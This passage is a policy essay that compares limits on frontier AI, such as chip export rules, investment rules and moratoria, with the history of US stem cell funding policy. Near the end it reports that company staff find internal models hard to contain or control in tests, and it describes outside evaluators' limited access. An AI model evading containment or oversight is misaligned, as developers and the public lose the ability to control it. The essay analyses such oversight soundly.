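Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as doing research or building a website. Its founders started the business in China, and the agent attracted worldwide attention in March 2025. The next month Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the outbound rule applied to the investment.

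Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it did not, because Manus built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and did not train a large model itself. If they were right, a threshold based on training compute missed a company whose product was valuable because it used models that others had trained.

That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off much of its Chinese staff. The rule may have encouraged the move, since a company outside China could raise American money more easily. But Manus also had other reasons to leave. It had customers abroad and relied on American models that it could not officially offer in China.

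Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials began a review, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus's move out of China had been enough for it to receive American investment, but the Chinese government still had power over its founders and claimed authority over technology they had developed in China.

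### Which limits follow a company abroad

| Limit | What it attaches to | Effect if a US developer goes abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Construction in one place | Stops at the border |
| Chip export licence | The chips | Follows, where the rules require a licence |
| EU compute threshold | Models on the European market | Follows, unless the developer avoids that market |
| Investment rule | American investors | Follows Americans, but not foreign investors |

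A national moratorium without an export ban would push chips abroad, but only as fast as companies could find power for them. If it prevented 20 gigawatts of American construction and companies could open only 4 extra gigawatts overseas in the first year, the leakage rate would be 0.2. If they had opened 16 by the third year, it would be 0.8. Sanders's export ban is meant to prevent this, and it could work for as long as the best chips depend on American technology.

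An investment rule aimed at American frontier developers would have different gaps. Google and Meta can pay for training from their profits, so the rule would mostly affect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that raise money from investors. Those companies already have large foreign backers, including Japan's SoftBank, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's GIC. If the rule applied only to American investors, foreign ones could buy a larger share of the companies, which might then have more reason to move abroad.

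The government could also restrict what Americans do for a developer abroad. The October 2022 chip rules barred US citizens and permanent residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule for training frontier models would force a developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to leave its American researchers behind or persuade them to break the law. It would not stop the many foreign citizens in American laboratories who could legally go.

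## When is it worth delaying work, or moving it elsewhere?

A limit that sent some American AI development to Abu Dhabi might still achieve what its supporters wanted, depending on their goal. It would satisfy people who object to spending public money on the work, even if every project found another funder. But it wouldn't lower a worldwide risk if all the work moved, and might raise it if the work went to less careful people.

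| Aim | If all the work moves | If the work happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taxpayers from paying for a wrong | Succeeds | Makes no difference |
| Save embryos | Fails | Helps if a substitute arrives in time |
| Keep a rival country behind in AI | Fails if the rival gets the work | Succeeds while the rival's delay lasts |
| Lower a worldwide risk from AI | Fails, and may raise the risk | Helps if people use the time to make AI safer |

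### Not paying for a wrong

In 2001, President Bush mainly wanted to limit the use of federal money. In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) said the government would cross a "fundamental moral line" if its funding could "sanction or encourage" further destruction of embryos. He left privately funded scientists free to continue, and credited them with creating the stem cell lines he was making eligible for federal funding.

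The fullest account of the reasoning is in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), which took no side on the policy. The report explained that a government that funds an activity, rather than merely allowing it, declares in the country's name that the activity is worthwhile. It also drew on an old idea in moral philosophy, that a person may benefit from someone else's past wrong without sharing the guilt if they took no part in it, do not encourage anyone to repeat it, and reaffirm that it was wrong. Bush's cut-off date was meant to avoid encouraging anyone to repeat the wrong.

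On this reasoning, evidence that the policy slowed research or moved it to other funders does not show that it failed. Critics have to dispute the policy's aim, as many did.

Michael Sandel, a Harvard philosopher who served on the council, summarised the policy as "don't fund, don't ban". In a passage quoted in Reason's *Stem Cell Vote and the President Bush's Moral Inconsistency*, he argued that if taking an embryo's stem cells were as bad as killing a baby for its organs, Bush should have banned it rather than let it continue with private money.

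The American Prospect (2001) pointed to fertility clinics, which Bush also left alone. British clinics had discarded nearly 300,000 embryos while producing about 50,000 babies. At the same ratio, American clinics would have discarded about 600,000 embryos in a decade. Thomson's group used 7.2 embryos per stem cell line. At that rate, the nearly 1,600 lines known worldwide by 2012 would have taken about 11,500 embryos, or 2% of the American clinics' estimated total. Both estimates are rough, but a president who mainly wanted to save embryos would have had more reason to restrict the clinics.

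Some opponents of abortion thought Bush had allowed too much. Brown, writing for the American Life League in *Analysis of George W. Bush's embryonic stem cell decision*, said the decision disqualified Bush from calling himself pro-life.

Sandel's objection is strong against anyone who thinks an embryo has the same moral status as a baby. It is weaker against people who are unsure what an embryo is and would rather not destroy it, or who don't want to make fellow citizens pay for something those citizens abhor. The council described supporters of both kinds. It also acknowledged that strong moral opposition alone can't settle a spending question, since governments spend taxes on wars that some taxpayers consider deeply wrong.

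Bush's policy only partly achieved even this modest aim. It helped bring about Proposition 71, so Californians who objected to embryo research had to pay for it through their state taxes instead.

A legislator who felt the same way about frontier AI could easily keep federal research money out of large training runs. But people who want to restrain frontier AI mostly fear what it might do, and that danger does not depend on who paid for the training.

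### Did the limits hasten a substitute?

If Bush's policy sped up Yamanaka's development of induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which are made by reprogramming adult cells, it did more to protect embryos than we would conclude from the leakage figures alone.

Yamanaka opened his first laboratory in December 1999, 20 months before Bush's speech, and then set out to make such cells. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (2012), he explained that bigger laboratories were already turning embryonic stem cells into heart and nerve cells, and that his was too small to compete. He also wanted to avoid using embryos and to make cells that patients' immune systems would not reject. At the time, Japan did not allow him to use human embryonic stem cells.

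His group searched databases for genes that were especially active in mouse embryonic stem cells, and had 24 candidates by 2004. The group tested them in ordinary mouse cells that would survive a certain drug only if they started to resemble embryonic cells. No single gene worked. Kazutoshi Takahashi, a member of the group, then added all 24 at once, and several colonies survived. He left out one gene at a time to see which ones mattered, and the group found that four were enough. The same four worked in human cells the following year.

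American funding rules therefore cannot explain why this search began. Japan's own restriction may have encouraged it, though Yamanaka had other reasons too.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had sat on Bush's council, nevertheless gave Bush some of the credit for the breakthrough. In The Irish Times' *Bush's stem cell stance thoroughly vindicated*, he argued that Bush had made the country face its moral discomfort about embryos, and that this had helped lead Thomson and others to an alternative. Thomson, whose Wisconsin group had also just reprogrammed human cells, disagreed. He and Leshner wrote in *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research* that the breakthrough had come despite the restrictions and depended entirely on earlier embryonic stem cell research. Fossett, in *Bush and iPS cells*, added that scientists had an economic reason to look for a simpler and cheaper source of cells,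 whatever the president thought.

Yamanaka's account supports Thomson's view that the earlier research was important. Getting from mouse to human cells took scientists 17 years with embryonic stem cells, but only one year with iPS cells. By then they knew how to grow such human cells and what they should look like. Yamanaka said his group could never have made human iPS cells without the earlier reports on human embryonic ones. If governments had stopped that research everywhere in 1998, the substitute would probably have come later.

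The policy may have done more to speed the adoption of iPS cells than their discovery. *Policies aimed at curtailing embyronic stem cell research would also hurt iPS* (Conger, 2011) describes a study of more than 2,000 papers by Christopher Scott of Stanford University and his colleagues. Papers on human iPS cells rose from two in 2007 to 158 in 2010. Only 12 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in 2001, when that research was at the same stage. Scott's group attributed the difference mainly to policy.

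But the fields started from different positions. By 2007 many laboratories already knew how to grow such cells, and they no longer needed embryos to make them. Americans wrote a larger share of the early iPS papers than of embryonic stem cell papers. The policy may have pushed them towards iPS cells, or they may just have been quick to take up a new technique.

At first, iPS cells added to embryonic stem cell research more than they replaced it. Of the 158 iPS papers in 2010, 98 also used embryonic stem cells, often to compare the two. iPS cells replaced embryonic cells gradually. NIH now receives fewer new embryonic stem cell lines for review, and Science Japan (2026) reports that in March 2026 Japan conditionally approved two products that use iPS cells.

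### What to do with a delay

A rule that only delays work can end up preventing it if a substitute appears in the meantime, even if the rule did nothing to create that substitute. A laboratory that could not derive a new embryonic stem cell line in 2005, for example, might no longer have wanted one in 2010.

Delay also harms patients who would have benefited from the work. If a treatment would help 10,000 patients a year and arrives two years late, 20,000 patients miss it. The same applies to any medical advance that a slower AI industry would postpone.

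For AI, a delay could give researchers time to find better ways to control models, and governments time to prepare for them. By the earlier estimates, chip controls may have delayed Chinese AI by three to 17 months. That delay was useful to anyone who wanted the United States to stay ahead, but it did much less for safety worldwide because American developers kept training larger models.

A delay is worth more if safety research can continue during it. Yamanaka needed what others had learned from human embryonic stem cells, and safety researchers often need capable models to study. A pause on larger training runs that left existing models open to researchers would resemble Bush's policy of limiting federal funding to research on existing stem cell lines. A rule that cut off all access to powerful models for researchers would stop some of the safety work the delay was meant to allow.

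### Have people held back other technologies?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, disputed the common assumption that someone will always build a valuable technology. She pointed out that countries have largely avoided human cloning and the genetic enhancement of people without coordinating much, although both might have given them an advantage.

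Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, made a similar case in 2022, using a long list of delayed or abandoned technologies. Countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argued that we underestimate restraint because a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. But he thought AI lacked some features that had made restraint easier, such as a long and uncertain path to any profitable product.

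The stem cell record partly supports Maas. Like the sawyers, some scientists thought the law was stricter than it was, and they bought equipment they did not need. The shortfall in American papers after 2001 probably includes projects that nobody started, which are as easy to overlook as an unbuilt weapon. But work that moves to a company or a foreign partner can also escape notice, which can make restraint look more successful than it was.

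Embryonic stem cell research also differs from Grace's examples in that scientists generally wanted to do the work the government would not fund, and they looked for other money. By contrast, most doctors consider it unsafe to start a pregnancy with an edited or cloned embryo. Restraint seems to last longer when the people with the necessary skills share the reasons for it.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the work typically doesn't just move to another country. A successful centre needs investors, skilled people and a supportive culture, which are hard to assemble elsewhere. Its main example is nuclear power, where strict American regulation seems to have slowed the development of new reactor designs worldwide.

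Few American stem cell scientists emigrated, which fits this argument. But the American field survived the limits, and scientists could work with foreign partners without leaving home. The argument may apply better to a rule that stopped frontier training in the United States. Foreign developers learn from American models and research, so they might slow down too, at least until they reached the point where the Americans had stopped.

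### Choosing the right comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer recommends choosing a comparison by the technology's features, especially how dangerous it is, how much it costs to develop, whether it depends on physical things governments can control, and whether people agree about the risk.

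By these standards, stem cells are a poor guide to controlling chips. A laboratory could derive a stem cell line for far less than a frontier training run costs, and cell lines spread almost as easily as software. Encryption, as Vermeer describes it, is a closer match for trained models. American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still obtained it, and American software companies appear to have lost sales.

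The stem cell record is more useful on agreement about risk. In the 1970s, biologists worldwide voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA experiments while they worked out safety rules. Vermeer attributes this to a small community with shared concerns about technical risks. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored the call. Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks.

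Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment for 30 years even though Americans still disagree about embryo research. A funding ban can survive deep disagreement because it assures opponents that federal money won't pay for the research, while supporters can continue it with other funds. A rule that stopped the research altogether would have needed much wider support.

### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

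A common objection to slowing AI is that careful developers would stop and reckless ones would overtake them. The strength of this objection depends on how likely a rival is to do the work instead, and how much more dangerous that rival would be.

Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's version would have a 15% chance. If the careful developer stops and there is a 50% chance that the rival builds the model instead, the risk falls from 10% to 7.5%. Stopping makes things worse only if the chance of replacement, which works like a leakage rate, is higher than:

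break-even leakage rate = risk from the careful developer ÷ risk from the rival

Here the break-even rate is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. If the rival were five times as dangerous as the careful developer, the rate would be 0.2. This calculation leaves out rivals who will build the model anyway. If the careful developer withdraws in that case, it removes one danger, but also a competitor that might have used its own AI to defend against the rival's.

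Some displaced stem cell work went to careless groups, such as Hwang's team and some American fertility clinics, but some went to Britain and California, which had strict rules. Anyone who argues that restricting AI would push work to less careful developers therefore needs to say who would take over and what rules they would follow.

The best Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for much longer than that. Chip controls might prolong the lead, and so might the pause itself, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from.

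Grace also questioned whether a race makes sense. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with the weapon, whatever the other does. If an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, including its makers, there is no benefit to building it first. A government that believed this would have good reason to stop and to try to convince its rivals. A government that thought the danger was small, or that only its rivals would lose control, would keep going. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

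### Losing sight of the work

A government that refuses to fund research gives up some of its ability to observe and influence that research. Bush acknowledged in his speech that federal money helps ensure that scientists share their discoveries widely. His council noted that universities that take federal money for some of their research often apply federal ethical standards to all of it. Clinics that relied on patients' fees to fund fertility research had no such obligation.

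A company can take AI development out of public view without relocating it, by training a model and letting only its own staff use it, perhaps to write software or to help develop the next model. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

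Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals and careless customers, but also from most outside researchers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

A law that required approval before release, but not before training, would give companies another reason to use models internally without releasing them. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the officials still depend on the companies' own assessments.

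Outside evaluators now have some access too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter if a company released a model before the evaluators published their findings.

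This access does not depend on federal money, so a company that lost all its government contracts could keep its evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit examiners, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. If a restriction moved frontier training to another developer, that developer could refuse to admit any evaluators.
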